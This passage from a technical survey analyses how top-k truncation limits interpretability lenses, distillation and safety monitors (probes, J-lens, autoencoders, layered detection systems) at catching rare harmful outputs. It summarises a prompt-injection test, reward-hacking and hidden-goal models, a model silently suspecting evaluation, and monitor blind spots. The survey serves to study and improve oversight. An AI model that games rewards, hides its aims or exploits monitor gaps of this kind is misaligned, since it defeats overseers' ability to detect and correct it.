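| Head plus sampled tail | 256 + 256 | 0.067 | 0.637 | 1.062 | 8.2 | 50.9 |
| Head plus sampled tail | 512 + 512 | 0.067 | 0.649 | 1.073 | 8.5 | 49.8 |
| Sampling only | 512 | 0.194 | 0.879 | 1.334 | 8.2 | 50.0 |
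| Sampling only | 1,024 | 0.656 | 1.309 | 1.693 | 8.4 | 47.5 |
| Sampling only | 1,536 | 1.073 | 1.618 | 1.944 | 8.7 | 45.5 |

Top-k lenses did better at the final layer, while sampled-tail lenses did better on average and in the early layers. The final-layer result is weaker. When Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated the 1,024-token runs with three random seeds, the sampled-tail lens ranged from 0.045 to 0.067 at that layer, and the top-k lens stayed near 0.046. The average and early-layer results barely changed. Truncation always saved memory, but it saved time only at k = 256. At k = 1,024, training ran at less than half the speed of training with the full KL.

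The lenses also ranked tokens differently in the early layers. Pettyjohn and colleagues compared the 100 likeliest tokens from each lens with those from a larger reference lens trained on the full KL, and measured how well the rankings agreed. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the sampled-tail lens scored 0.24 in the early layers and the top-k lens scored −0.08. One likely reason is that the top-k objective puts no limit on the logits of tail tokens, so some of them can enter the lens's top 100. This would make an early-layer top-k lens prone to showing tokens that the model doesn't favour, which is a different fault from hiding rare ones.

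Small differences in the table mean little. In runs where the lenses had at most half as many adjustable parameters, the sampled-tail lens ended with a lower mean KL than the lens trained on the full KL (0.661 versus 0.696 in one case). Since the sampled-tail objective only estimates the full KL, such a gap must come from noise or from how training proceeded.

The last three rows are the strangest. These runs sampled the whole distribution without an exact head, which is also unbiased, and more draws should make each estimate less noisy. Yet the final-layer KL rose from 0.194 with 512 draws to 1.073 with 1,536. The training loss fell from 2.42 to 2.32 with 512 draws but rose from 3.58 to 4.09 with 1,536 in the second half of training. Only the number of draws differed between these runs. Pettyjohn and colleagues conclude that this training recipe becomes unstable as the number of draws grows.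 They explicitly do not claim that larger unbiased samples are harmful in themselves, and they don't identify what causes the instability.

The zero-gradient theorem of Khanbayov and Kurban suggests how many directions had no effect on the loss when the top-k lenses were trained. This is an inference, because they proved the theorem for student models and nobody has tested it on OmniLens. The vector that enters the output layer has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in Llama 3 8B. With k = 512, the loss at a single position is therefore unaffected by at least 768 − 512 + 1 = 257 directions in GPT-2 Small and 3,585 in the 8B model. With k = 1,024, the theorem doesn't guarantee any such directions in GPT-2 Small. But the top-k lens still had a mean KL of 0.780 at that setting, compared with 0.600 for the full objective, so these directions can't account for the whole gap. Even when every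 direction affects the loss, the truncated gradient lacks the tail terms.

None of these figures measures accuracy on rare harmful tokens, which barely affect an average KL. Pettyjohn and colleagues also report a correlation between log probabilities across the vocabulary, which counts all tokens equally. But that correlation compares two lenses with each other rather than a lens with the model, and it can be high across 50,257 tokens even if the errors on a few of them are large.

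### Prompt injection and toxicity

A prompt injection is text that an attacker places in a prompt to override the user's instructions. Following an experiment by Belrose and colleagues, Pettyjohn and colleagues took multiple-choice questions and inserted a line telling the model to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer. They recorded the log probability that each layer's lens gave to every answer option, then used a detector trained only on clean prompts to find unusual patterns in these values. They scored the detector by the probability that it ranks a random attacked prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

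On the five easiest tasks, top-k lenses scored 0.998 and sampled-tail lenses 0.997, both on GPT-2 and on Llama 3 8B. Over all ten tasks, the scores were 0.836 and 0.834 on GPT-2, and 0.903 and 0.893 on the 8B model. The logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an activation without any training, did slightly better than both, scoring 0.844 on GPT-2 and 0.920 on the 8B model. Training on the tail therefore gave no visible advantage. This is unsurprising, because the detector used only the answer options and the attack usually changed the model's most likely output. On a typical task, the 8B model switched to the planted answer on 93 percent of the questions.

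Pettyjohn and colleagues come closest to comparing the two objectives on harmful content in their toxicity study. They ran 200 toxic prompts through a model and used a lens to decode the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. For each head, they counted how many of the 50 most likely tokens were on a list of toxic words. In the 8B model, they then either switched off the 15 heads with the highest counts or subtracted a "toxic" direction from the attention output of the layers containing those heads.

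| | Top-k lens | Sampled-tail lens | Reference lens, full KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic tokens counted, GPT-2 | 16,582 | 23,858 | 13,586 |
| Toxic tokens counted, 8B | 24,641 | 9,395 | 62,121 |
| Change in toxicity, heads switched off, 8B | +0.4% | −16.7% | −0.8% |
| Change in toxicity, direction subtracted, 8B | −27.8% | −17.6% | −23.3% |

The sampled-tail lens found more toxic tokens than the top-k lens in GPT-2 and far fewer in the 8B model. It was better for choosing which heads to switch off, but the top-k lens was better when the intervention subtracted a direction, though with slightly more loss of fluency. The reference lens is closer to the top-k lens in all four rows, whereas it should resemble the sampled-tail lens if learning the tail explained these differences. The comparison is rough, because the 8B reference lens reads a slightly different point in each layer and each intervention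 was run only once. The three kinds of lens identified the same head as the most toxic in the 8B model in all nine training runs.

The design could not have revealed a rare harmful output. The prompts were toxic, so toxic words were not especially improbable. The count included only the 50 most likely tokens, which truncated the output of even a lens trained on the complete distribution. The researchers also measured toxicity in text that the model generated by taking the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding).

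A third case study did favour the sampled-tail lens. It used questions that need two facts in sequence, such as the birthplace of a film's director. Adding the missing fact to the model's activations raises the probability of the right answer, and the researchers used each lens to choose the layer at which to add it. With a strong intervention on the 8B model, the layer chosen with the sampled-tail lens gave 61 percent of the largest possible gain, compared with 59 percent for the reference lens. The top-k lens reached 34 percent because it selected the final layer. Better accuracy in the middle layers can evidently matter, though the answers here are neither harmful nor especially rare.

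Researchers could test this directly by making a model produce a harmful completion with a known, very low probability. They would then train one lens on truncated output distributions and another on complete ones, and compare how each ranks the completion's first tokens. No published experiment appears to have done this.

### Students trained on a few teacher tokens

Anshumann and colleagues studied the same choice in distillation, where storing a teacher's complete distributions can be impractical. They estimated that storing them for a trillion tokens with the Llama 3 vocabulary would take 128 petabytes. They trained 300-million-parameter students on 10 billion tokens with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, and varied how much of the teacher's distribution the students saw. Their top-k method truncates only the teacher's distribution.

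In the table below, loss measures how badly the student predicts the next token of real text. Calibration error is the average gap between the student's confidence and how often it is right.

| What the student sees | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 tokens | 3.04 | 10.6% |
| Top 12 tokens | 2.87 | 4.7% |
| Top 50 tokens | 2.80 | 2.2% |
| Top 300 tokens | 2.76 | 1.5% |
| Top 50 tokens and a tail bucket | 2.77 | 0.4% |
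| About 12 randomly drawn tokens | 2.75 | 0.8% |
| Complete distribution | 2.75 | 0.7% |

A student trained without any teacher reached a loss of 2.81, so keeping 25 tokens or fewer was worse than not distilling at all.

The gradient explains the overconfidence. If a is the teacher's total probability for the kept tokens, the gradient for a kept token's logit is

a × Q(v) − P(v)

which is zero when Q(v) = P(v) / a. With a = 0.8, a token that the teacher puts at 40 percent ends up at 50. The student therefore learns the renormalized distribution even if nobody renormalizes the teacher's probabilities.

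Random sampling replaces the top-k list with tokens drawn according to the teacher's probabilities. The student's target is then the share of draws that each token received, which is noisier. Anshumann and colleagues prove that keeping the top k gives the smallest possible error at any single position, but that this error is in the same direction every time, whereas sampling errors cancel out over many positions. They checked this by comparing gradients with those from the complete distribution. The top 12 tokens gave a gradient 58 degrees off, and the top 300 gave one 30 degrees off, while about 12 randomly drawn tokens came within 4 degrees.

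The result also held at a larger scale. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, a 3-billion-parameter student and 100 billion training tokens, the student's loss was 2.50 when it trained on the teacher's top 12 tokens, 2.35 with random sampling and 2.34 with the complete distribution. Sampling tokens uniformly from the vocabulary made training diverge, so an unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to use.

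This is hard to reconcile with OmniLens, where pure sampling failed with hundreds of draws. Anshumann and colleagues found no such failure when they increased the number of distinct tokens to 57. They trained a whole model, whereas OmniLens trained small adjustments to activations. They also normalized the sampled weights into a proper distribution. Nobody has tested which difference matters.

Good calibration also doesn't guarantee accuracy on rare dangerous tokens. The errors cancel only because a student trains on billions of positions. If a token becomes dangerous after one unusual kind of prompt, few of those positions are relevant, and at a probability of one in a million the token would almost never appear among a dozen draws.

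### When the student writes the training text

Many developers now let the student generate the text and have the teacher score it. They often use the reverse KL, whose gradient is

Σ Q(v) × log( Q(v) / P(v) ) × ∇log Q(v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Differentiating also produces an extra term, Σ Q(v) × ∇log Q(v). Over the whole vocabulary this term is zero, because the probabilities always sum to one.

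Yang and colleagues consider a third way of truncating, besides the renormalized objective and the plain truncated sum. The plain sum can push up the dropped logits because an extra term in its gradient does not fully cancel over the kept tokens alone. The third method removes that term by treating the logarithm as a constant during differentiation, but its gradient is still biased because it omits the tail's contribution.

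We can estimate the missing part from the text the student is already generating. Let h be the exact contribution of the kept tokens and G(A) the tail correction computed from the sampled token A. An existing estimator uses h at every step and adds G(A) whenever A falls in the tail. It is unbiased, but the corrections are rare and large. A reasoning trace of 30,000 tokens with 98.4 percent of the probability on the kept tokens has fewer than 500 corrections.

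Yang and colleagues reduce the noise by predicting the correction in advance. Their estimator is

h + m × B + J × ( G(A) − B )

where m is the student's tail mass, J is 1 if the sampled token falls in the tail and 0 otherwise, and B is a prediction of the average tail correction. They obtain B from the total tail masses of the two models, as in a tail bucket. Since J equals 1 with probability m, the last term averages m × (true tail average − B). The two terms with B cancel, leaving h plus m times the true tail average, which is the full gradient. This works for any B chosen before the draw. A good B only makes the estimate less noisy.

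They calculated the variance of the gradient exactly at fixed points in generated text, keeping four teacher tokens. Compared with using the sampled token alone, the existing estimator reduced the variance by 27 to 56 percent, and their estimator reduced it by 52 to 75 percent. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 student on mathematics with a 27-billion-parameter teacher.

| Training objective | Unbiased by design | Average score on four mathematics tests |
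|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | – | 42.9% |
| Top-k, forward KL | no | 43.6% |
| Top-k, reverse KL | no | 44.8% |
| Top-k and a tail bucket | no | 48.2% |
| Sampled token only | yes | 44.0% |
| Sampled token with a noise-reducing baseline | yes | 48.9% |
| Exact head, sampled tail | yes | 45.7% |
| Exact head, predicted and sampled tail | yes | 50.1% |

The biased tail bucket beat two unbiased methods, so removing bias helps only if the noise stays manageable. The "unbiased" labels in the middle column don't strictly hold for these runs, because the student sampled its text with p = 0.95 and k = 20 and could never draw most tail tokens. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the condition for unbiasedness. When they removed the filters, their method kept its lead over two others, although all three did worse on average over training.

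Drawing tokens from the student also limits how much it can learn about rare ones from the correction. If the student gives a token a probability of one in a million, it draws that token about once in a million tries, even if the teacher's probability for it is a thousand times higher.

### A rare token that decides the answer

Mathematics scores depend on many tokens at once. Shen and colleagues instead tracked a single token, the tool-call token. On direct-answer prompts, the teacher's top 32 tokens hold 99.99 percent of the probability but almost never include it.

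The student model learned from two teachers, one trained to call tools and the other to answer directly, and each training example went to the appropriate teacher. The tool teacher always ranked the tool token first, so its truncated lists of likely tokens trained the student to use it. The direct-answer teacher's complete distribution would have trained the student to avoid the tool token, but its truncated lists left that token out. After training, the student called a tool on 14.2 percent of the prompts that needed a direct answer.

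To test whether truncation was responsible, the researchers put the missing token back into the second teacher's lists with its exact logit. Restoring it only at the start of each answer hardly helped. Immediate tool calls fell from 13.4 to 3.1 percent, but later calls rose from 0.8 to 10.4 percent. Restoring the token at every position reduced the overall rate to 3.7 percent. Adding an unrelated tail token of similar probability left the overall rate at 13.3 percent, so the length of the list was not the cause. The researchers also applied an update of the same size to an unrelated token's logit, and the rate was still 11.7 percent.

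This is the strongest evidence that omitting one token can change what a model does. The correction also reduced the share of required tool calls that the student made, from 91 percent to 79 percent. Shen and colleagues did not include a student trained on the complete vocabulary, so it isn't clear how much of the problem that would have solved.

Many researchers nevertheless choose k by how much probability the top k tokens retain. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses k = 16 because those tokens hold most of the teacher's probability and take little memory. The lists of Shen and colleagues met that standard almost perfectly.

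A remedy that takes less compute is to add the student's own top 32 tokens to the teacher's. This reduced unnecessary calls to 7.4 percent and kept 87 percent of the necessary ones, while training steps took 16 percent longer. It works because the student assigned the tool token too high a probability, which put the token on the student's list. A monitoring lens that assigns a dangerous token too low a probability would leave it off its own list, and if the model also assigns the token a low probability, the combined list would still omit it.

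### Cases where truncation did little harm

For many purposes, the tail makes no practical difference. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) compares only the student's top k tokens and a single bucket for the tail. It reports no significant loss of performance, explaining that most of the vocabulary is uninformative at any given step. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) also uses a bucket, but notes that this doesn't constrain how probability is divided among the tokens in the tail.

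In reinforcement learning, developers often add a KL penalty to stop a model from drifting too far from its starting point. In *Efficient KL Divergence Estimation via Truncated Top-K Integration for Large Language Models*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) computed this penalty from only the top 8 or 16 tokens. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and compared the results with three penalties based on the sampled token alone. The better of their two versions had the highest score in 15 of 16 comparisons, though choosing the better of two favours their method. They compared it with noisy estimators and not with the complete sum, so the experiment mostly shows the benefit of reducing noise. They also warn that the truncated penalty could in principle encourage a model to move probability into the tail, where the penalty doesn't apply, and recommend always including the sampled token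 to guard against this.

*JuDi* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares KL divergence computed from only the likeliest tokens with KL computed from the whole vocabulary. In its system, a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts a token when the KL between the two models is below a threshold. At three of the four thresholds tested, using the top 20 or 200 tokens gave school-mathematics scores equal to or slightly above those from the whole vocabulary. At the strictest threshold, accuracy fell from 87.5 percent with the whole vocabulary to 86.0 with 20 tokens and 86.4 with 200. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to the many KL values that lie close to a strict threshold, where a small error can reverse the decision. A safety monitor that raises an alarm at a low threshold could be vulnerable for the same reason.

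Truncation can even strengthen a hidden trait. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) studied how a student model picks up a teacher model's preference from unrelated text. They trained a small teacher on documents describing bears as people's favourite animal. A student then wrote continuations of ordinary text. The researchers removed any mention of bears from this text and trained the student on the teacher's top k tokens at each position. The student came to favour bears at every reported value of k, and the preference was strongest with k between 5 and 30, rather than with the full vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. They left out k = 1 because it badly damaged the student's command of language.

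The preference survived truncation because it affected the teacher's likeliest tokens. The teacher placed bear-related tokens among its top 10 more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. When Tang and colleagues removed 43 animal names from the comparison at k = 10, the effect shrank sharply but did not disappear. A short list of tokens can therefore carry a trait that the text doesn't show, as long as the trait affects likely tokens. The experiment did not include a trait that affects only unlikely tokens.

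## Published tools and deployed monitors: where each leaves out unlikely tokens

A tool can compute a score for every token in the vocabulary but not show most of them to its user. This is easier to fix than losing information during training, because the missing scores can be recomputed by running the model again. But the user usually has to know which token to ask for, which is hard when nobody knows how the harmful answer begins.

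### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces an output token back to the internal features that raised or lowered its logit. The researcher first replaces the model's feed-forward layers with transcoders, networks that imitate those layers using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed while tracing effects, so each direct effect is an activation times a weight. For example, a feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 towards "Sorry" adds 1.5 to that token's logit. The feature's activation can be broken down in the same way into contributions from earlier features and from the words of the prompt.

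An open-source package, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), does this for open models of up to 27 billion parameters. It adds output tokens to the graph, most likely first, until it reaches one of the default limits mentioned earlier, ten tokens or 95 percent of the probability. Suppose a model refuses a request by opening with "Sorry" at a probability of 0.97, while "Sure", which would begin a compliant answer, has 0.001. "Sorry" alone exceeds 95 percent, so it is the graph's only output node. A feature that promotes "Sure" may still appear if it also affects "Sorry", but the graph won't show its effect on "Sure".

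The user can change both settings. If 14 tokens are likelier than "Sure" and together hold 0.996 of the probability, including "Sure" requires a threshold above 0.996 and a limit of at least 15 tokens. The package then prunes the graph, by default keeping the nodes that account for 80 percent of the influence on the output. In the method of Ameisen and colleagues, this step weights each output token by its probability, so "Sure" has about a thousandth of the weight of "Sorry". Even with "Sure" included, pruning would probably remove the features that matter only to it.

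It is simpler to name the target. Version 0.5.0 of *circuit-tracer* accepts custom targets, which can be the logits of particular tokens or directions in the model's internal space. The documented command-line options don't include this, so the user has to work in Python. A direction is useful here because the softmax denominator cancels when one probability is divided by another:

log( P(Sure) / P(Sorry) ) = z(Sure) − z(Sorry)

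In the example, the logit difference is ln(0.001 / 0.97), or about −6.9. A graph of this difference would show which features lower the compliant opening's logit relative to the refusal's and which raise it. That is closer to what a safety researcher wants to know than a graph of "Sorry" alone.

A custom target removes the cutoff only for a token the researcher has thought of, at one position in one prompt. If a harmful answer consists of eight fairly likely tokens, each might appear in its own graph under the default settings, but someone would have to build eight graphs, adding the answer's previous token to the prompt each time.

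### The Jacobian lens

A researcher with no particular output in mind can start from an activation instead. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly an activation disposes the model to output it, immediately or later in the text.

The method rests on small changes. If one number in an activation h at some layer rises slightly, the final-layer vectors at the same position and at later positions change slightly too. The Jacobian is the matrix that lists all these rates of change. Anthropic's researchers average it over source positions t, over the same and later positions t′, and over a thousand prompts that resemble pretraining text:

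J = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(chosen layer, t)

To read an activation, they multiply it by J and apply the model's usual output steps, where W is the matrix that turns a final vector into logits:

lens(h) = softmax( W × norm( J × h ) )

The logit lens is the special case in which J changes nothing.

The J-lens's scores don't estimate next-token probabilities. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens's top token across a range of layers was "orange", which was unrelated to the sentence. The J-lens can therefore show words to which the next-token distribution gives very low probability, so it is more promising for finding rare outputs than a lens trained to match that distribution.

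Readers still mostly see the highest-ranked tokens. The interactive display shows the top token at each layer and position, though a user can "pin" any token to see its rank at all of them. The experiments used several cutoffs, and some used none.

| Words tracked | Situation | Cutoff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fake", "trick", "secretly" and similar | Ordinary coding requests to models with training that led to cheating on code tests | Top 10 | Strong signal at the start of the answer, almost none in the baseline model |
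| "reward", "bias" | A model with a hidden aim of pleasing the reward models that score its training | Top 25 | Present on all three kinds of prompt, never in the baseline |
| "damn" | Copying a sentence while trying not to think of something | Top 5 | 82% of trials, against 30% before post-training |
| "sorry", "loss", "grief", "sympathy" | A user mentions a bereavement in passing | None (rank) | At or near the top while the model reads the message, more so after post-training |
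| "BUT" and other words of conflict | An answer that begins with the option the model disfavours | None (share of lens probability) | "BUT" much stronger than in the controls |

The second experiment also tried the logit lens, which showed neither "reward" nor "bias" in its top 25. This comparison is coarse because the logit lens scores those words too, but the cutoff treats a word ranked 26th the same as one ranked 26,000th. A rerun could record each word's rank instead.

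A monitor could also drop the ranking and score a small fixed list of warning words. Each token t has a J-lens vector v(t), a row of the product W × J, and the token's logit is roughly v(t) · h, up to a scaling factor that varies with the activation. Anthropic's researchers use this form to check whether one concept exceeds a threshold. With activations of 4,096 numbers, scoring 500 words takes about two million multiplications per position, compared with 524 million for a vocabulary of 128,000. The monitor would score every listed word, however low it ranked. But each word would need its own threshold, since "trick" often appears in harmless text, and dangers that the list's compilers did not foresee would have no score. The coding experiment in the table used a similar design, but it counted a listed word only when it reached the top ten.

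Even when every score is kept, the lens is still limited by its vocabulary of single tokens. The name of a chemical may break into several tokens that mean little separately. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes extensions for longer words and phrases.

The averaging is also meant to separate a general disposition to say a word from uses that occur only in a particular context. If a pattern of activity leads to a harmful word in one context out of a million, a sample of a thousand prompts has about a 0.1 percent chance of including that context. Even if the sample included it, that context would contribute only a thousandth of the average. The lens might still show the word if the activation resembles the word's usual vector, but nobody seems to have tested this with a rare context.

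Some information also affects the output without reaching the top of the list. The researchers gave the model a passage whose next word had to be in the past tense. When they asked for the next word, the model got the tense right, but "past" never entered the top ten at any position in the passage. When they asked when the events took place, "past" appeared. The part of an activation that a sparse combination of J-lens vectors can express accounted for at most 10 percent of its variance, but it mattered far more than the remainder for what the model could report. Swapping this part of one concept for another put the new concept among the top five answers in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5 percent. If a harmful habit works like the choice of tense, affecting the output without the model needing to name it, the lens could miss it at any cutoff.

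In the coding experiment, the models that had learned to cheat gave no J-lens signal on requests unrelated to code. A disposition that appears only on rare prompts may likewise give no signal on common ones.

In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. It sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. It then filters out "spurious readout tokens". In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. Both changes remove noise, but they could also remove unusual contexts and tokens, which can look much like noise. Tests on ordinary reasoning steps wouldn't show whether anything important had been lost. The code is public, so users can examine the filter.

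### Ranked lists and top-token interfaces

Cutoffs are just as common in research with older lenses. Pettyjohn and colleagues, for example, use top-50 toxicity counts and top-100 rankings. For GPT-2, a top-100 score leaves out 99.8 percent of the vocabulary. A dangerous token can climb from rank 40,000 to rank 101 without changing the score, which changes only when the token reaches rank 100. Since a lens already computes scores for all tokens, researchers can avoid this omission by saving the ranks of the tokens they care about.

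Customers of a commercial model usually can't do the same, because the provider decides how many probabilities to return. OpenAI's Java library, with its placeholder for tokens outside the top twenty, is one example. A short list does at least put a ceiling on what it omits. If the listed probabilities sum to S and the smallest of them is q, then

P(any one unlisted token) ≤ the smaller of q and 1 − S

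Suppose the twenty listed tokens have a total probability of 0.999 and the least likely of them has a probability of 0.00002. No unlisted token can then exceed 0.00002, but at a million queries a day, a token with that probability would still begin about 20 answers a day. The unlisted tokens together have a probability of 0.001, enough to begin about a thousand answers a day. These limits may be reassuring for an ordinary product, but they are much too loose to rule out a one-in-a-million failure.

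Some of the missing information is recoverable if the interface lets a user add a number b to a chosen token's logit and reports probabilities after the change. A token with original probability p then has the new probability

p′ = p × e^b / (1 − p + p × e^b)

which rearranges to

p = p′ / ( p′ + (1 − p′) × e^b )

With b = 10, the probability of a one-in-a-million token rises to about 2.2 percent, which may be enough to put it on the list. The second formula then recovers the original probability. Like pinning a token or naming a target, this works only for a token the user already suspects. Without such a control, an outside tester has to sample answers and count how often the token appears.

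### Activation probes

An activation probe never turns an activation into tokens, so there is no vocabulary to cut. In its simplest form, a researcher collects activations from examples with and without some behaviour and subtracts one average from the other:

w = average(h, with the behaviour) − average(h, without it)

The score of a new activation is w · h, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

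Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) used such a difference of averages to find an internal signal of reward hacking (satisfying the measure that training rewards without doing the intended task). The examples were simple, synthetic code, but one of the internet texts that activated the signal most strongly was about computers that manufacturers had designed to run fast only during speed tests. Goodfire reports that probes for this signal generalized well beyond their training data and caught cases that another language model missed when reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

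A probe also has an easier task than a tool that must predict a rare answer in advance. While a model is refusing a request, its activations may contain no usable trace of the harmful answer it gives once in a million tries. But when the model does sample the unlikely opening of that answer, the opening becomes part of its context, and the probe can read the activations of the harmful answer as the model writes it. A deployed monitor therefore has to recognize a harmful answer when one occurs, but doesn't need accurate probabilities for rare tokens.

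A probe's blind spots come from its training examples. It may miss a kind of harm whose activations differ from all of them, and its builders may not find out if their tests contain the same kinds of harm as the training set. Goodfire had many cases to work with because it found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. But few people will have hundreds of real examples of a failure that happens once in a million answers.

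When harmful answers are rare, even an accurate probe can also raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose one answer in a million is harmful, and a probe catches 95 percent of harmful answers while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of the rest. In a million answers, it would raise about a thousand false alarms and at most one correct alarm. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but makes the probe miss more harmful answers.

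### Natural language autoencoders

A probe answers one question that somebody chose beforehand. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool that needs no such choice. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared error

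‖ h − reconstruction(description of h) ‖²

over activations from pretraining-like text. The finished systems recover 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

A description can use any words in any combination, so it isn't limited to single tokens, as the J-lens is, or to a ranked list. But the objective still favours what is common. Suppose a concept matters in one activation out of a million, and leaving it out of the description would lose 5 percent of that activation's variance. The average loss would rise by only 0.000005 percent of the variance, when 20 to 40 percent is already missing. A rare token adds little to the full KL for a similar reason.

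These tools can sometimes describe things that were absent from their training text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a model with the same kind of hidden aim as in the J-lens experiment. Its developers had used invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study to teach it that reward models have known biases. The autoencoder's training text contained none of these documents, yet its descriptions mentioned reward-model bias and sometimes named the study. AI agents using the autoencoder to audit the model could find the root cause of its behaviour without access to the model's training data.

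Two details limit what this result shows. The verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so it started with whatever that model had learned from the documents. The hidden aim also left traces on ordinary prompts, including a request for an omelette recipe, so the test did not involve a rare state of the model. The choice of layer mattered too. When the autoencoders were trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, their explanations mentioned individual biases but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

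The descriptions also contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so they often read for themes and repetition. This is a sensible guard against invented details, but it would also lead a reader to discount a harmful intention that appeared in only one description.

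A verbalizer has to write a passage for every activation it explains, which takes a lot of compute, so the researchers applied it to only 50 tokens of each response when they looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test. The descriptions showed this suspicion in more than 5 percent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced it. But on an evaluation about blackmail, the tool found less suspicion than the model openly stated. The responses ran to thousands of tokens and the remarks about testing took up only a small part of them, so the 50 tokens could miss those remarks.

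If the telling passage is 30 tokens long in a response of 3,000, the chance that 50 randomly chosen tokens include at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − 30/3,000)^50 ≈ 0.39

so the tool would skip the passage entirely in about six responses out of ten. A user can undo this cut by reading more positions, at a higher cost. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the resulting percentages are good for comparing evaluations but are not calibrated: a figure of 20 percent does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20 percent of the time.

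### Monitors in use and the cases they miss

Developers now use several of these methods together. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that uses activation probes first, then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, after which a human responds. Cost is one good reason to put probes first, since Goodfire says that having a second language model judge outputs at scale is slow and prohibitively expensive.

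Layers can also reduce the false alarms in the earlier example. If a reviewer correctly dismisses 99 percent of the thousand, about ten remain. But each layer can also miss real cases. If each of four layers received only what the previous one had flagged, and flagged 95 percent of the real cases that reached it, 81 percent would get through all four.

Lindsey (2026) argues in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, because written reasoning has become less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

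To find out what its monitors miss, OpenAI tests them on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic and conducts red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for failures. Each of these can find a weakness, but a clean result says less than it may seem to. Suppose a monitor catches all 50 cases in a test. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of this is (1 − m)^50. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the largest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

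m = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

or about 6 percent. A handy approximation is three divided by the number of cases.

| Known cases, all caught | Miss rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

The calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the harmful cases the monitor will encounter. Recorded incidents are rarely a random sample, because they include only cases that somebody noticed. If the monitor flagged most of those incidents, the test set leaves out the cases it missed, and a perfect score is nearly guaranteed. Simulated attacks avoid this problem, but they include only what their designers thought of.

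Audits of traffic can turn up failures that nobody imagined, provided the auditors also read transcripts that raised no alarm. The volume of traffic makes this difficult. According to Goodfire, a recent Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts. If auditors read a random sample of 10,000 of these and found no missed cases, the upper limit on missed cases would still be about 0.03 percent of the traffic, or about 144,000 transcripts.

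Auditors can learn more from the same effort by reading more of the transcripts that a probe scored just below its threshold, then weighting each one by how common such scores are in the traffic. This method, called importance sampling, helps when missed cases tend to have fairly high scores. A failure unlike anything in the probe's training examples might score as low as an ordinary request for a recipe, and auditors would then be less likely to draw it than if they had sampled at random.

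## Repeated sampling: how often models that usually refuse produce harmful answers

The most direct way to look for rare harmful answers is to ask a model the same question many times and check every answer. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, and it can reveal failures that no tool was designed to detect. The main difficulty is checking so many answers reliably.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

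Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and used no jailbreaks, meaning wording designed to get around a model's refusals. Five open models with safety training each answered every request once by greedy decoding, then 10,000 times by random sampling. A small language model trained as a judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

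| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These are the percentages of requests that got at least one harmful answer, so Llama-3.1-8B could reach 74 percent even if only 0.007 percent of its 3.13 million answers were harmful.

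A harmful answer can begin much like a refusal. When asked how to forge identity documents, Llama-3.1-8B refused in one sample with "I can't provide information". Another sample began "I can provide you with general information", warned that forgery is illegal and then started to list steps. The judge scored the second sample 0.75, just enough to count as harmful.

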